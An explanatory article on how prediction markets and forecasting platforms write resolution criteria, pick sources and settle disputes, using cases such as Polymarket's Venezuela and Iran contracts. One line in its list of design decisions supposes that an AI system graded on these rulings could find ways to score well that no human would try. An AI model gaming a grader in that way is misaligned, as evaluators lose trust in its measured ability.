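# Ambiguous resolution criteria and disputes over how real-world outcomes are scored

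## What resolution criteria are and why outcomes need a ruling

Resolution criteria are the written rules that determine the answer to a question about the future. They specify what must happen, by when, and according to whom. Anyone who grades predictions against later events needs them, including forecasting websites, betting markets, two friends with a wager, and researchers who test how well an AI system can forecast. The simplest questions are yes-or-no, such as whether the United States would strike Iran by February 28, 2026. A forecaster answers with a probability, while a trader on a prediction market buys a contract that pays $1 if the answer is yes and nothing if it is no.

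The price of such a contract also works as a probability. The Iran contract traded at 20 cents one week before its deadline. Anyone who put the chance of a strike above 20% expected to gain by buying, anyone who put it lower expected to gain by selling, and their trades moved the price. But nobody can collect until someone outside the trading has established what happened. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) treats this dependence as the weak point of the whole arrangement. The person, committee, group of voters or computer program that establishes what happened is the resolver, and its recorded decision is the ruling.

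### Event, record and ruling

The event is what happens in the world. The record is what people can later find out about it, from a news report, a government table or a league's results page. The ruling is what the resolver decides after comparing the record with the criteria. Usually the three agree, and nobody notices that they are different.

The Iran strike was an easy case of this kind. American forces struck on February 28. A week earlier, 25 contracts with different deadlines were still trading on Polymarket, a blockchain-based prediction market. The 18 with deadlines on or after February 28 resolved yes, and the seven with earlier deadlines resolved no. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) dates this and 207 other geopolitical events by the first Web report that met the market's rules. It avoids using the time of the ruling because that depends on how long the platform's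 procedure takes. The rules determine which reports count. For example, news of a missile launch does not satisfy a rule about missiles entering Israeli airspace.

Fan and colleagues used their report dates to work out what each ruling should have been, and matched Polymarket's actual ruling in 345 of 351 markets (98%). This figure somewhat overstates how well the process works, because they had kept only occurrences that a single report can settle and had excluded events whose dates conflicted with the market.

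In messier cases, an event may go unrecorded, or the resolver may miss the record. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes both problems. An expert checked 100 machine-written questions, and one had no answer because a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection it relied on. Another question in the paper asked whether the US Treasury's sanctions office would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its list. The AI agents resolving it searched the Web, took the lack of results as evidence that nothing had happened, and got the answer wrong.

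Even when the facts are clear, they may not fit the answers a question allows. The 2024 World Blitz chess championship had two declared winners, Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi, but Polymarket's format allowed only one outcome to count as true. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) gives this as an example of a ruling that departs from the facts. People can also agree on what they see but disagree about what a word means. In June 2025 the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, wore a dark jacket, shirt and trousers to a NATO summit. Traders had put more than $200 million into a Polymarket question on whether he would wear a suit before July. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) recounts that traders disagreed over whether the outfit was a suit, and that the final ruling was no.

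Metaculus, a forecasting website, has separate labels for two of these failures. Its administrators rule a question Ambiguous when what happened is too uncertain, for instance because reports conflict. They annul a question when the question itself is unclear, even though the facts are clear enough, or when events have overturned one of its assumptions. Forecasters get no score in either case. Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract. If two careful readers reach different but reasonable interpretations, one of them will score badly through no fault of their own.

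### What depends on the ruling

Polymarket warns traders that a market's title only describes the question and that the rules below it determine the result. The ruling then sets the payout, which is $1 for each winning share and nothing for each losing share.

Scores depend just as closely on the ruling. The most common, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with yes coded as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the ruling is yes and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it is no. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

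The 1 or 0 in that formula is the ruling, and the event affects the score only through that ruling. If the strike takes place and the resolver wrongly rules no, a forecaster who said 80% still gets 0.64. If q is the chance of a yes ruling, a forecaster who states p has an expected score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q. A forecaster who wants the best expected score should therefore state the probability of a yes ruling, even if it differs from the probability of the event. Someone who is 95% sure of an event, but thinks the resolver has a one-in-ten chance of missing it if it happens, should say about 86%.

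A single Brier score is weak evidence of anyone's skill, because each question yields only one outcome. Bosse and colleagues point out that an evaluator needs many questions to tell a forecaster who is right to say 70% from one who wrongly says 60%. On their set of 1,499, Google's Gemini 3 Pro averaged 0.134 and OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 0.149, a gap that would mean nothing on a handful of questions. But each question needs a ruling, and careful rulings are slow. Their expert took an average of 13 minutes per question with AI assistance, which would come to about 325 hours for the full set. The time required is one reason platforms have settled on such different people to make the rulings.

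### Who writes the questions and who rules

On Metaculus, where people state probabilities and do not trade, any logged-in user can propose a question. Moderators choose among the proposals and edit them. Only administrators can rule on outcomes, except that a Resolution Council, which is a named individual or panel, decides a few unusually important questions. Administrators can also change a ruling they find to be mistaken.

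Polymarket users can suggest markets, but they must supply the rules and sources along with the question, according to *Suggesting Markets*. The company does not rule on results itself and hands most of them to UMA, an oracle, meaning a mechanism that reports real-world outcomes to the blockchain program that pays traders. UMA accepts a proposed answer unless someone puts up money to challenge it, and holders of UMA's tokens vote on persistent disputes. Markets on whether an asset's price will go up or down use an automatic price feed instead. Polymarket can issue a clarification after trading has begun, but its help page *How Are Prediction Markets Resolved?* describes a finished ruling as permanent.

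Kalshi, an exchange supervised by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, both lists and rules on its own contracts. Kota describes an internal operations team that checks each outcome against sources named in advance, and an Outcome Review Committee that handles unclear cases.

On Manifold, which runs mainly on play money, the user who writes a question normally decides its outcome too. The newsletter essay *The Right to Ask a Question* discusses what the blogger Scott Alexander calls the "original Manifold vision", a site where users would write and decide their own questions, including subjective ones, for real money. A Polymarket employee has said that Polymarket will next let users open markets without permission, so the two sites may come to differ less in who writes the questions.

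### How often something goes wrong

Published figures range from 0.2% to about 8%. Besides the works already named, the sources are a post by UMA itself, which seems to date from spring 2025, and *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which reconstructed Polymarket's history from blockchain records.

| What went wrong | Counted against | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
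| Metaculus annulled the question | Metaculus questions, historically | about 8% | Bosse and colleagues |
| Someone disputed an assertion to UMA | All assertions | 2% | UMA |
| Someone disputed a proposal to UMA | All proposals | about 1.5% | Kota |
| A Polymarket entry drew a dispute (558 entries) | 140,582 entries, open and closed, in October 2025 | 0.4% | Wen and colleagues |
| Someone disputed a proposal to UMA (4,334 disputes) | 2,123,464 proposals up to September 2026 | 0.2% | Jia and colleagues |

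It would be a mistake to conclude that Metaculus questions are twenty or forty times worse than Polymarket's. An annulment is a final admission that a question could not produce a fair score. A dispute is a challenge to somebody's proposed answer, and the challenge often amounts to "not yet". UMA reports that more than 80% of disputes concern proposals that came too early, which leaves roughly 0.4% of all assertions facing a challenge on substance. (The same post then claims that UMA's voters converge on one answer in 99.6% of the requests that reach a vote. That looks like 100 minus 0.4, with the denominator switched along the way from all assertions to the few that voters ever see.)

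The 0.4% implied by Wen and colleagues' count matches UMA's figure only by coincidence. Their 140,582 entries include markets that were still open, many of which nobody had yet had reason to dispute. Counting disputes also gives a higher number than counting disputed markets, because one market can be disputed twice before it goes to a vote. Jia and colleagues count 2,358 disputed markets, under 1% of those UMA had settled. The number of settled markets has grown with huge numbers of routine ones, such as those on whether a cryptocurrency will pass a given price, which leave little to argue about.

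The date of each figure also matters. From September 5, 2025, Polymarket could allow only people with a good record to propose answers. Disputes fell by 68% in the first month compared with August, according to UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025). The 2% figure predates that change, and the 1.5% figure, which Kota reports second-hand, probably does too. Jia and colleagues' count is the best of these figures for how often proposals are disputed, though it averages over the platform's whole history.

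The 8% annulment rate for Metaculus is less well supported than the claim often cited with it, that machine-written questions do better. Bosse and colleagues cite no source for the 8%, and it presumably includes Ambiguous rulings, because Metaculus had no separate category for annulment until April 2023. They estimate a rate of 3.9% for their own questions, but this rests on three annulments in a sample of 100, and the 95% interval of 1.1% to 8.4% includes the Metaculus rate. An annulment rate also depends partly on how thoroughly the resolver checks the questions, and their automated resolver annulled only five of all 1,499, or 0.3%.

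Disputes seem to be concentrated in markets where more money is at stake. Traders had put $972 million into the disputed entries that Wen and colleagues found, roughly a fifth of it on the Zelensky question alone. That is about $1.7 million per entry, compared with an average of about $46,000 across all 2.37 million Polymarket markets up to September 2026, based on Fan and colleagues' totals. The contrast is exaggerated because many small markets opened later, and the two teams may count volume differently.

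These figures don't measure how often rulings contradict the criteria, because a false proposal can go unchallenged and a correct one can be disputed. Estimating the error rate requires checking a random sample of rulings against the facts. Bosse and colleagues did this for their automated resolver and found four errors in 100.

### The decisions a designer has to make

Most of what can go wrong with a ruling depends on choices that someone made, or failed to make, before the question opened. In rough order, the designer has to decide:

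1. how to word the criteria so that different readers will apply them the same way;
2. which source will settle the question, and what happens if that source changes its method or disappears;
3. how to stop people with a stake in the answer from altering the event or the record;
4. who rules, whether the platform's staff, a committee, token holders or a language model;
5. when to annul, when to reverse a wrong ruling, and what then becomes of the scores and payments;
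6. whether the rulings are good enough to train or grade an AI system, which may find ways to score well that no human forecaster would have tried.

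## Writing criteria that different readers apply the same way

A question's title is usually too short to determine how the question should resolve. People can bet on "Will the US invade Venezuela?" and then argue for weeks about whether it happened. Whoever writes the criteria has to define the contested words, set any threshold, fix the time window and its time zone, decide whether the event or its confirmation must fall inside the window, list the edge cases they can foresee, and provide a default for the rest. Leaving out any of these steps can easily cause a dispute, but defining the key word doesn't always prevent one. Polymarket's contracts on Venezuela and on peace with Iran both did so, and their definitions still didn't settle whether what happened counted.

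### Defining the contested words

On January 3, 2026, US forces seized the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and his wife in Caracas. Quartz reported that the raid killed 75 people. Traders had bet more than $10.5 million on Polymarket over whether the United States would invade Venezuela, and many of them assumed they had won.

Polymarket disagreed, because the contract had its own definition of an invasion. As Brow, in *Polymarket Sparks Outrage, Settling $10.5M Venezuela Invasion Market as ‘No’*, reports, only a military offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela" would count. Trump had said that the US would "run" the country, which sounds a lot like control. Polymarket then added a note to the contract. Trump's remark, which he made while also referring to talks with the Venezuelan government, did not "alone" turn a "snatch-and-extract mission" into an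 invasion. The implied chance of a yes ruling fell below 5%. (Brow's headline describes the market as settled, but contracts with deadlines in March and December were still open.)

Some traders accused Polymarket of changing the meaning of the bet after the fact. The accusation seems unfair, since the contract's test was control of territory, and a force that seizes one man and leaves does not control any. The definition was still a poor one. It replaced a dispute over the meaning of a word with a dispute over what the US government intended, which outsiders cannot observe and officials may describe differently from one day to the next. "US ground forces hold a town, port or airfield in Venezuela for at least 72 hours" would have been much easier to check. Polymarket did settle as yes a related contract on US forces in Venezuela, whose presence reporters can observe.

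The word "permanent" caused a far larger dispute that June. The United States and Iran had announced a two-week ceasefire in April, and Polymarket had contracts on whether they would agree to a "permanent peace deal" by various dates. Trading in these contracts had passed $345 million by June 15, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Polymarket Traders Clash Over $345 Million Iran Peace Market* (2026).

The drafters wrote the rules with some care. Manifold's *US x Iran permanent peace deal by June 30?* (2026) reproduces the version with a June 30 deadline. The agreement had to state explicitly that hostilities between the two countries "have ended or will permanently cease", or use equivalent language. An "explicitly temporary" agreement, such as an extension of the April ceasefire, did not qualify. The two countries could establish a deal by signing or formally adopting a written text, or both governments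 could give "clear public confirmation that a qualifying agreement has been definitively established". Statements about progress did not count.

On June 14 the two governments announced a memorandum of understanding. Calcalist's *Was the Iran deal real?* reports that it described the end of military operations as "immediate and permanent" but also committed the parties to negotiate a final agreement within 60 days. Clause 14 referred to a "final deal" that the UN Security Council would endorse, according to Struct (2026), a site that reproduces Polymarket's contracts. The formal signing came on June 17. Traders in the contract with a June 15 deadline could therefore argue over whether the memorandum counted or only a final deal would, and over whether the relevant date was the announcement or the signing.

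One question was whether the deal was permanent. The case for yes rested on the memorandum's wording, which Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, had repeated, 杨 reports in *Polymarket伊朗和平合约陷争议*. The case for no was that the two sides had put off other issues, including Iran's nuclear program and sanctions, and had agreed to reopen the Strait of Hormuz for only 60 days. On the contract's terms, yes looks like the better reading. The test was what the agreement indicated about hostilities, not whether the peace would hold, and a text that announces a permanent end to hostilities meets that test even if it leaves other issues for later.

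The other question was whether the deal existed by June 15, which is a closer call. Nobody had signed anything, so a yes ruling depended on public confirmation from both governments. Trump had written that the deal "is now complete", and Iran's Supreme National Security Council later confirmed that the two countries had finalized a memorandum, according to The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026). Omer Agniyahu, one of the losing traders, argued that the US never made the required kind of official statement and that Iran retracted its own before the deadline. Ynet's *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket's Iran deal ruling*, which reports his argument, describes the rule as requiring both governments to confirm that they had *signed* the agreement. The rule text on Manifold uses the phrase "definitively established" instead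 and doesn't mention a signature. That weakens the losers' case, though it leaves open whether Iran's statements before the deadline were definitive.

UMA's token holders ruled yes. More than 99% of the voting power backed that ruling when The Block reported on June 17, although by Agniyahu's count seven large holders had about half of it. The same day, Trump said of the memorandum to reporters, "If I don't like it, we'll go back to shooting at them". Some of the losing traders have threatened to sue.

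Trading continued throughout the dispute. 杨 put the volume of the June 15 peace contract at up to $66 million as the dispute began, and Calcalist later put it at $177 million. If both count volume the same way, more than half of the trading took place after the two governments had announced their deal, when the main thing left to predict was how the voters would interpret the rules.

The drafters had sorted agreements into permanent and temporary ones, but the actual document was provisional and announced a permanent end to the fighting. One more sentence in the criteria, stating whether an agreement that schedules talks about a final agreement can qualify, would have removed the larger of the two arguments.

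### Thresholds, deadlines and late news

Numerical criteria leave less room for interpretation, but they can still be ambiguous at the boundaries. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* lists Polymarket questions on the 2024 US election whose answers a language model could not sort into a consistent set. In one group, on the winning margin in Iowa, a margin of exactly 4% satisfied two answers that were supposed to be mutually exclusive. In another, traders had to say which state Trump would win "by the largest margin", but the question did not specify the opponent. A market on the number of named storms avoided the boundary problem by offering the answers fewer than 16, 16 to 20, 21 to 25, and more than 25, so that every possible count belonged to exactly one of them.

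The machine-written questions that Bosse and colleagues published are good models for writing these criteria. One is about whether coal's share of US electricity generation for October 2025 would be at least 16.00% in a named government publication. The two decimal places show the resolver how precisely to read the figure. Another requires eight F-16 fighters to "physically arrive" in Bulgaria by 23:59:59 UTC on December 31, so a signed delivery contract or a ceremony at the factory would not count.

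A deadline is ambiguous without a time zone. Polymarket's Iran contracts ran until 11:59 PM Eastern Time, which is 7:29 the next morning in Tehran. An announcement made at 7 AM on June 16 in Tehran would therefore have met the June 15 deadline.

Question writers can easily overlook the difference between when something happens and when people find out. One question from Bosse and colleagues requires a NATO member's military to shoot down a Russian drone. Another requires Poland or Romania to "officially confirm" that a Russian drone or missile entered its airspace. If the deadline is December 31, an incursion on December 30 that the government confirms in January would count under a rule about the incursion but not under a rule about the confirmation.

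Traders disputed the outcome of a Polymarket contract on whether Strategy, a company known for its huge bitcoin holdings, would sell any bitcoin before May 31, 2026. They argued that the company had made a sale in time. But it disclosed the sale in a filing with the US securities regulator only after the deadline, The Block reports, and UMA's voters ruled no.

Either ruling would have been fair if the criteria had made the choice clear in advance. If the drafter counts any sale inside the window, whenever the proof arrives, the question matches what most people would take the title to mean. The resolver then can't rule no at the deadline, so the criteria also need a cut-off for late evidence. If the drafter requires both the sale and the news of it by the deadline, the resolver can close the question on time, but the window is shorter than the one in the title. If a company reports its sales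 a week late, a question about May covers only about the first three weeks of the month. Forecasters who don't notice this will give probabilities that are too high, and they will look overconfident about the company when they have misread the rules.

### Edge cases and defaults

A reasonable drafter would not have expected the outcome of the 2024 World Blitz Championship. Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi were seven games into their final when Carlsen suggested that they share the title. According to *Carlsen, Nepomniachtchi Agree To Share World Blitz Title, Ju Wins Women's*, no two players had shared an individual world chess title before. Normally the tie-break would have continued until somebody won (RNZ, 2025). *World Blitz Championship*, the report by the governing body, FIDE, confirms that they shared a single title, the Open, although *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* says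 the two men won different sections of the event.

Polymarket had given each leading player a separate yes-or-no contract. According to the rules on Struct, Hans Niemann's contract would resolve no as soon as he could no longer win, or if the organizers cancelled the event or had not finished it by March 31, 2025. A catch-all contract covered any winner without a contract of his own, and Struct's copy of its rules says it would instead resolve yes if the event was cancelled. So whoever wrote the rules had planned for an event with no winner and made sure that exactly one contract would still pay, but the rules don't cover two people winning.

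Using the sport's own tie-breaking procedure is often a good way to deal with ties. Bosse and colleagues use the league's official procedure in a question on whether the Toronto Maple Leafs would lead their ice hockey division. This approach would not have helped here, because the players and organizers had abandoned their sport's procedure. A sentence about payment would have helped, such as "if the organizers declare more than one champion, each champion's contract pays an equal share of $1".

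No list of edge cases will be complete, so criteria need a default. On Polymarket, a contract usually resolves no unless its conditions for yes are satisfied. This works well when evidence is missing. The Iran contract had the same default, which did not help because the traders disagreed about whether the conditions had been satisfied. Unclear wording needs a separate provision. The drafter might specify that the narrower reading applies, or that the resolver cancels the question.

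### A worked example

Suppose that in January 2026 someone proposes the question "Will AI solve a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2026?" The Clay Mathematics Institute, a US foundation, named seven such problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each. Six were still open at the start of 2026. The question's title leaves a lot unspecified, even though it refers to an official list.

A question about whether AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2026 could define "solve" by the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize rules. Under those rules, a solution must appear in a qualifying outlet, normally a refereed journal. At least two years must then pass, and mathematicians must generally accept the result. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the only one of the problems solved so far, in 2002 and 2003, and the institute awarded him the prize in 2010. Under this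 definition, a proof that first appears in 2026 could not count before 2028, so the answer would be no whatever AI achieved that year.

The Yang–Mills problem concerns the theory behind the strong nuclear force. The official problem requires a proof that the quantum version of the theory exists and that it has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that the theory exists, and in November a committee of five outside experts accepted it, but the mass gap was still open. Someone holding a yes contract could sincerely argue that AI had solved a Millennium problem, while someone holding no could reply that it had proved only one of the two required parts.

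In November 2026, mathematicians proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof solved a whole problem, but they had produced it "with AI", which could mean anything from a system that found the argument to one that tidied up somebody else's.

A finished version might read as follows.

1. **Problems.** This question covers the six Millennium Prize problems that were open on January 1, 2026, as the Clay Mathematics Institute's official descriptions stated them on that date.
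2. **Solution.** Only a complete proof or disproof of an official statement counts. A proof of one part, or of a special case, does not.
3. **The AI's part.** The people announcing the result must state in writing that an AI system produced the whole argument, or the step that they identify as decisive. Checking, editing and literature searches do not count.
4. **Window.** The full proof must be publicly available by 23:59 UTC on December 31, 2026.
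5. **Confirmation.** By June 30, 2027, at least three specialists who took no part in the work must have stated publicly that the proof is correct. If a proof checker has verified it, two are enough, provided they confirm that the computer version matches the official statement. Nobody needs to have won the prize.
6. **Default.** If any condition remains unmet on June 30, 2027, the answer is no. If the evidence about the AI's part conflicts, the resolver cancels the question. An error that someone finds after that date does not change the ruling.

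This text clearly excludes the Yang–Mills proof. The Riemann proof counts if it passes the test in the third clause, and the experts have until the following summer to check it.

The third clause is still the weak one because it relies on people who may want the credit for themselves or their product. The committee that accepted the Yang–Mills proof complained that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind it, so a resolver should not expect announcements to be neutral about who did what. A drafter could tighten the clause by requiring the prompts and the full record of the AI's work, but companies often keep those private, and the resolution would then depend on whether they were disclosed. It seems better to accept some vagueness and let the default settle unclear cases.

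### How far better wording can help

If unclear wording caused most disputes, a careful reader should be able to predict which contracts will be disputed. Wen and colleagues tested four language models on 549 Polymarket contracts that had been disputed and 549 that had not. The models saw only each contract's rules and dates, along with twelve other contracts as examples. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

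Their figures imply that Claude flagged 34% of the disputed entries and 20% of the others. The difference is real, but only about 0.4% of all entries are disputed, so a flag from Claude would raise the chance of a dispute to just 0.7% or so, and more than 99 of every 100 flags would be false alarms. OpenAI's GPT-4o was right on only 40% of the 1,098 entries, too far below the 50% expected from guessing to be due to chance. Traders had disputed the entries it flagged less often than the ones it passed. Perhaps it was reacting to long rules full of exceptions, which may be long because somebody had already found and fixed gaps in them.

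Wen and colleagues conclude that the clarity of the rules plays no decisive role and that disputes come mainly from events, such as conflicting reports and slow official confirmation. The claim about events is plausible. Sports made up 31.5% of the disputed entries, the largest share, and sports rules rarely leave much to interpret (though sports may also be a large share of all the entries). The claim about clarity goes too far. UMA reports that more than 80% of disputes challenge an answer that someone proposed too early, and nobody can predict those from the rules. The experiment mixed them with the smaller number of disputes about meaning, and a test restricted to the latter might find a stronger signal in the rules.

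Bosse and colleagues had AI agents with Web access draft 14,073 questions from 2,500 pieces of text, mostly news articles. Models without Web access had invented sources and written outdated questions, such as whether a space mission would fly in 2025 when its operators had already moved it to 2026. Another agent then added precise criteria to each draft.

Separate agents then checked whether each question was worth forecasting, whether its wording was ambiguous and whether another agent could resolve it. A question had to get the top grade on all three. After these checks and the removal of duplicates, 1,499 questions were left, or about one in nine. An expert checked 100 of them by hand and found three that needed annulment, none because of ambiguous wording. One needed it because of the government shutdown, and the criteria for the other two accepted only sources that did not publish the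 required data.

That result is consistent with Wen and colleagues' because the two teams studied different stages of question writing. Bosse and colleagues filtered raw drafts, which vary greatly in quality. Wen and colleagues compared finished rules that Polymarket's staff had already edited, which left much less variation for a model to detect. The two teams also counted different failures. A disputed question can still get a sound ruling, and nobody had money on the machine-written questions or any reason to contest a doubtful answer. When those questions did fail, the cause was something other than their wording, which is roughly what Wen and colleagues would have predicted.

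Before the outcomes were known, outside forecasters rated 149 of the pipeline's questions and rejected 12 (8%) as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. Yet ambiguity caused none of the failures among the 100 questions that the expert later resolved. The samples are small, and "otherwise flawed" covers other faults, but this is what one would expect if most gaps in a text never matter. A reader can find a gap in advance but can't tell whether it will affect the resolution. For example, a contract on a world chess title with no provision for a shared win had the same gap every year, and it made no difference until 2024.

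Checking drafts probably removes many bad questions, but Bosse and colleagues never resolved the rejected drafts, so nobody knows how many of those would have failed. Their check of the 100 also relied on a single expert, and one person can be sure of a reading that another would reject. To test whether different readers apply the same criteria the same way, an experimenter would have to give several people the same questions and evidence separately and count how often they disagree.

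### Precise rules and the point of the question

A contract can be precise and still miss what people wanted to know. One trader, whom Calcalist calls B., lost 100,000 shekels on the Iran contract because he was convinced that no permanent peace was possible until the two sides had dealt with the nuclear issue. His forecast looks reasonable as a judgment of whether the war was over, since Calcalist later reported that attacks by both sides had continued. But the contract paid out based on the wording and announcement of a document, and Chepkova (2026) observed in *Polymarket’s $354M Iran Dispute Exposes Prediction Markets’ Settlement Problem* that traders were by then arguing about "contract language and official paperwork".

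Resolvers still have good reason to follow the letter of the rules. Traders and forecasters can read the rules before they commit, and a resolver who may depart from them to serve the "real" question has a great deal of power over other people's money. Someone who had studied the Iran rules and bought yes would have been right to feel cheated if the resolver had ruled no because the peace looked shaky. But people who never trade also read the prices, and a contract titled "permanent peace deal" that trades at 99 cents misleads them if the shooting goes on, even if the resolver has applied the rules faithfully.

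Some drafters might add a sentence stating the question's purpose, for the resolver to use when the rules don't cover a case. This would probably have helped in the Strategy case, because the natural purpose was to learn whether the company would sell. It would not have helped with the chess title, because everyone knew who had won and the only problem was how to pay. In the Iran case it could have made things worse by giving the losing side a second text to quote against the rules. Criteria that include a purpose sentence should say that the specific rules override it. A simpler remedy is to make the title match the rules. B. might not have bet against a question with the clumsier title "Will the US and Iran announce an agreement declaring a permanent end to hostilities?"

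The other obvious response is to add detail, as Polymarket did in a later contract on whether the two countries would *physically* sign their deal by June 30. According to Struct (2026), electronic signatures do not qualify, but an agreement first signed electronically can still qualify if the parties later sign it on paper. They may sign separate documents, as long as both directly accept the same underlying agreement, and small differences in translation do not matter.

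Those rules would be hard to misapply, but few people care about the answer for its own sake. Each added condition takes the question further from whether there will be peace and gives a casual reader another detail to miss. Exact questions can also attract few traders. A contract on whether the Security Council would endorse the "final deal" had 48 traders and about $3,000 in volume when Struct recorded it, compared with $144 million for the June 15 peace contract. Much of that gap is due to the subject and to how long each contract had been open. Still, a price based on so little trading is a weak forecast, and a drafter who splits one broad question into several exact ones may end up with several weak forecasts.

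## Choosing the source that settles the question

A resolver needs evidence that an invasion or a peace deal took place, however carefully the criteria define it. The criteria can name a single resolution source, such as a government table or a league's results page. They can rank several sources, with later ones used only if earlier ones fail. Or they can leave the choice open and accept "a consensus of credible reporting", a phrase that recurs in Polymarket's contracts.

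Disputes are more common with some kinds of source than others. *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (2026) covers 529,408 markets, of which traders disputed 0.31%. The rate was 0.15% where a sports official settled the outcome and 0.26% for financial data feeds, but 1.01% where the contract had no identifiable source. This doesn't prove that naming a source prevents disputes, since a football score is easier to establish than most political claims, whoever reports it. Markets that relied on entertainment references such as box-office trackers had the highest rate, 3.79%. That is only 18 disputes in 475 markets, though even a cautious estimate from so few would be above 2%. Box-office sites publish weekend estimates and later replace them with final counts, which may partly explain the high rate.

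### One named source

When a question relies on a single source, everyone reads the same page and the resolver has little to weigh. Bosse and colleagues told their question-writing agents to prefer one source where possible and to aim for questions a person could check in about ten minutes. The weakness is that the answer then depends on an institution that probably doesn't know the question exists.

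In 2006 TradeSports, a betting exchange run from Dublin, listed a contract that would pay $100 if North Korea launched a test missile that left its airspace by July 31. On July 4 North Korea fired seven. The contract's rules, which a trader quotes in National Review's *From a reader*, made the US Department of Defense the source for both the launch and the exit from North Korean airspace. The department acknowledged the launches and said the missiles had landed in the Sea of Japan, but it did not say they had left North Korean airspace. President Bush's national security adviser had said at a briefing that they had. According to skirchner's *When a Nork Missile Launch is Not a Nork Missile Launch* (2006), that airspace ended 12 nautical miles from the coast.

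The exchange announced on July 17 that it had asked the department directly, had received no confirmation, and would not accept unverifiable confirmation from third parties. It then settled the contract at zero. By that point, Fortnow (2006) writes in *A Predictions Markets Mess*, the market was predicting only whether the Defense Department would acknowledge a launch, not the launch itself. The trader writing to National Review reported a last price of 33.5, which implied about a one-in-three chance of a yes ruling, even though nearly everyone following the event believed it had happened.

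Traders argued about whether the ruling was wrong or just unfortunate. In *north korean contract* (james, 2006), a discussion thread from that month, one trader said that the department had endorsed the White House's account and that its spokesman had confirmed the facts in private emails. Another replied that the people who had sold the contract would have complained just as loudly if the exchange had paid out without the confirmation its rules required. The second trader seems to be right about the rules. The Sea of Japan begins at the shore, so "landed in the Sea of Japan" doesn't strictly establish that a missile travelled 12 miles, and a private email is a poor basis for settling other people's bets. But the rules were bad, and the chief executive of TradeSports later conceded "an issue with our North Korean market definition", according to Midas Oracle's *Did BetFair mess the expiry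 of the 2006 US Senate prediction markets?*, whose author had lost money on the contract.

A commenter on Fortnow's post blamed the practice of naming a source in advance and wanted the exchange to use whatever evidence it saw fit. That would have produced a sensible answer here, but it would also have given the exchange much more discretion over its customers' money. A smaller change would also have worked. Polymarket's contract on a North Korean missile launch by the end of 2025, which Struct reproduces, accepts official government statements, reports from bodies such as the United Nations, or reports from reputable international media. It also drops the airspace condition, the one fact the Defense Department had no particular reason to publish.

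### A ranked list with fallbacks

Polymarket's main contract on the 2024 US presidential election ranked its sources. It would resolve when the Associated Press, Fox and NBC had all called the race for the same candidate. Lake (2024) explains in *Polymarket users who bet on the presidential election might not see payouts* that if this never happened, the contract would stay open and resolve to whoever took office in January. All three called the race for Donald Trump, and Polymarket paid out the day after the election.

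The arrangement left little room for argument. Three newsrooms with different audiences are unlikely to make the same mistake, and anyone can check whether they agree. The fallback was almost certain to produce an answer because someone would become president.

Resolving the main market on the inauguration could have kept traders' money locked up for another eleven weeks. It would also have changed what they were betting on slightly, because a candidate can win an election and die before the inauguration. Polymarket had a separate market on the inauguration alone, and on the day before the election it gave Trump 56%, against 58% in the main market, though a two-point gap may be noise.

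A ranking of sources works only if the resolver can tell when to move to the next one. In the election contract, the test was whether three named organizations had called the race for the same person. The missile contract could have included a test too: "If the Defense Department has not stated where the missiles went within 14 days, a public statement by the White House or by Japan's defense ministry is enough." Without such a test, traders will argue over whether the first source has failed or is just slow.

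### A consensus of credible reporting

For some events, the drafter hardly needs to name a source. Bosse and colleagues give the example of the Dalai Lama's death. Every major newspaper would report it, so "credible reporting" is good enough, and the question could still be resolved if one outlet didn't cover it. Open wording also works for events that become public in ways the drafter did not foresee.

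The phrase doesn't specify which outlets are credible, how many make a consensus, or whether they must report the fact itself. *Prediction market visualizations, betting, and uncertainty* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, quotes a trader whose market required particular words to appear in a speech. The speech aired on a radio show, which did not count as a source. An outlet that did count reported the speech but not the required words. The trader called this a "gray area".

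Listing the outlets solves part of the problem. The contract in Solflare's *When will Venezuela hold a presidential election?* names 14 American and international news organizations and bars their employees from trading. It doesn't specify how many of the 14 must report the election, or what happens if they disagree. This omission would matter a great deal in a contract on who won, though it hardly matters in one on whether an election takes place.

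After Venezuela's election of July 28, 2024, the electoral council, which President Nicolás Maduro's allies controlled, declared that he had beaten Edmundo González by 51% to 44%, but it published no records to support the figures, according to International IDEA's *Venezuela* (2024). The opposition posted what it said were more than 24,000 voting receipts showing a landslide for González. Waiting for better official data would not have helped, because the council had still not released results by polling station when the Carter Center (2025), which had sent observers, published its final report.

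Polymarket's contract on the Venezuelan election named "official information from Venezuela" as its primary source but added that "a consensus of credible reporting will also suffice". *Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Still Harmful*, a post written during the dispute, reproduces the full rule and tracks the price. Maduro's price had reached 95% after the official announcement, according to *Hedging Bets*, an anonymous article on the cryptocurrency site Rekt. Then the US government declared González the winner (GZERO Media, *US declares Edmundo González rightful winner of Venezuela election*). Maduro's price was 75% on August 2 and 57% on August 5. The market had resolved to González by August 6, with about $6 million staked. Rekt attributes the ruling to UMA's token holders.

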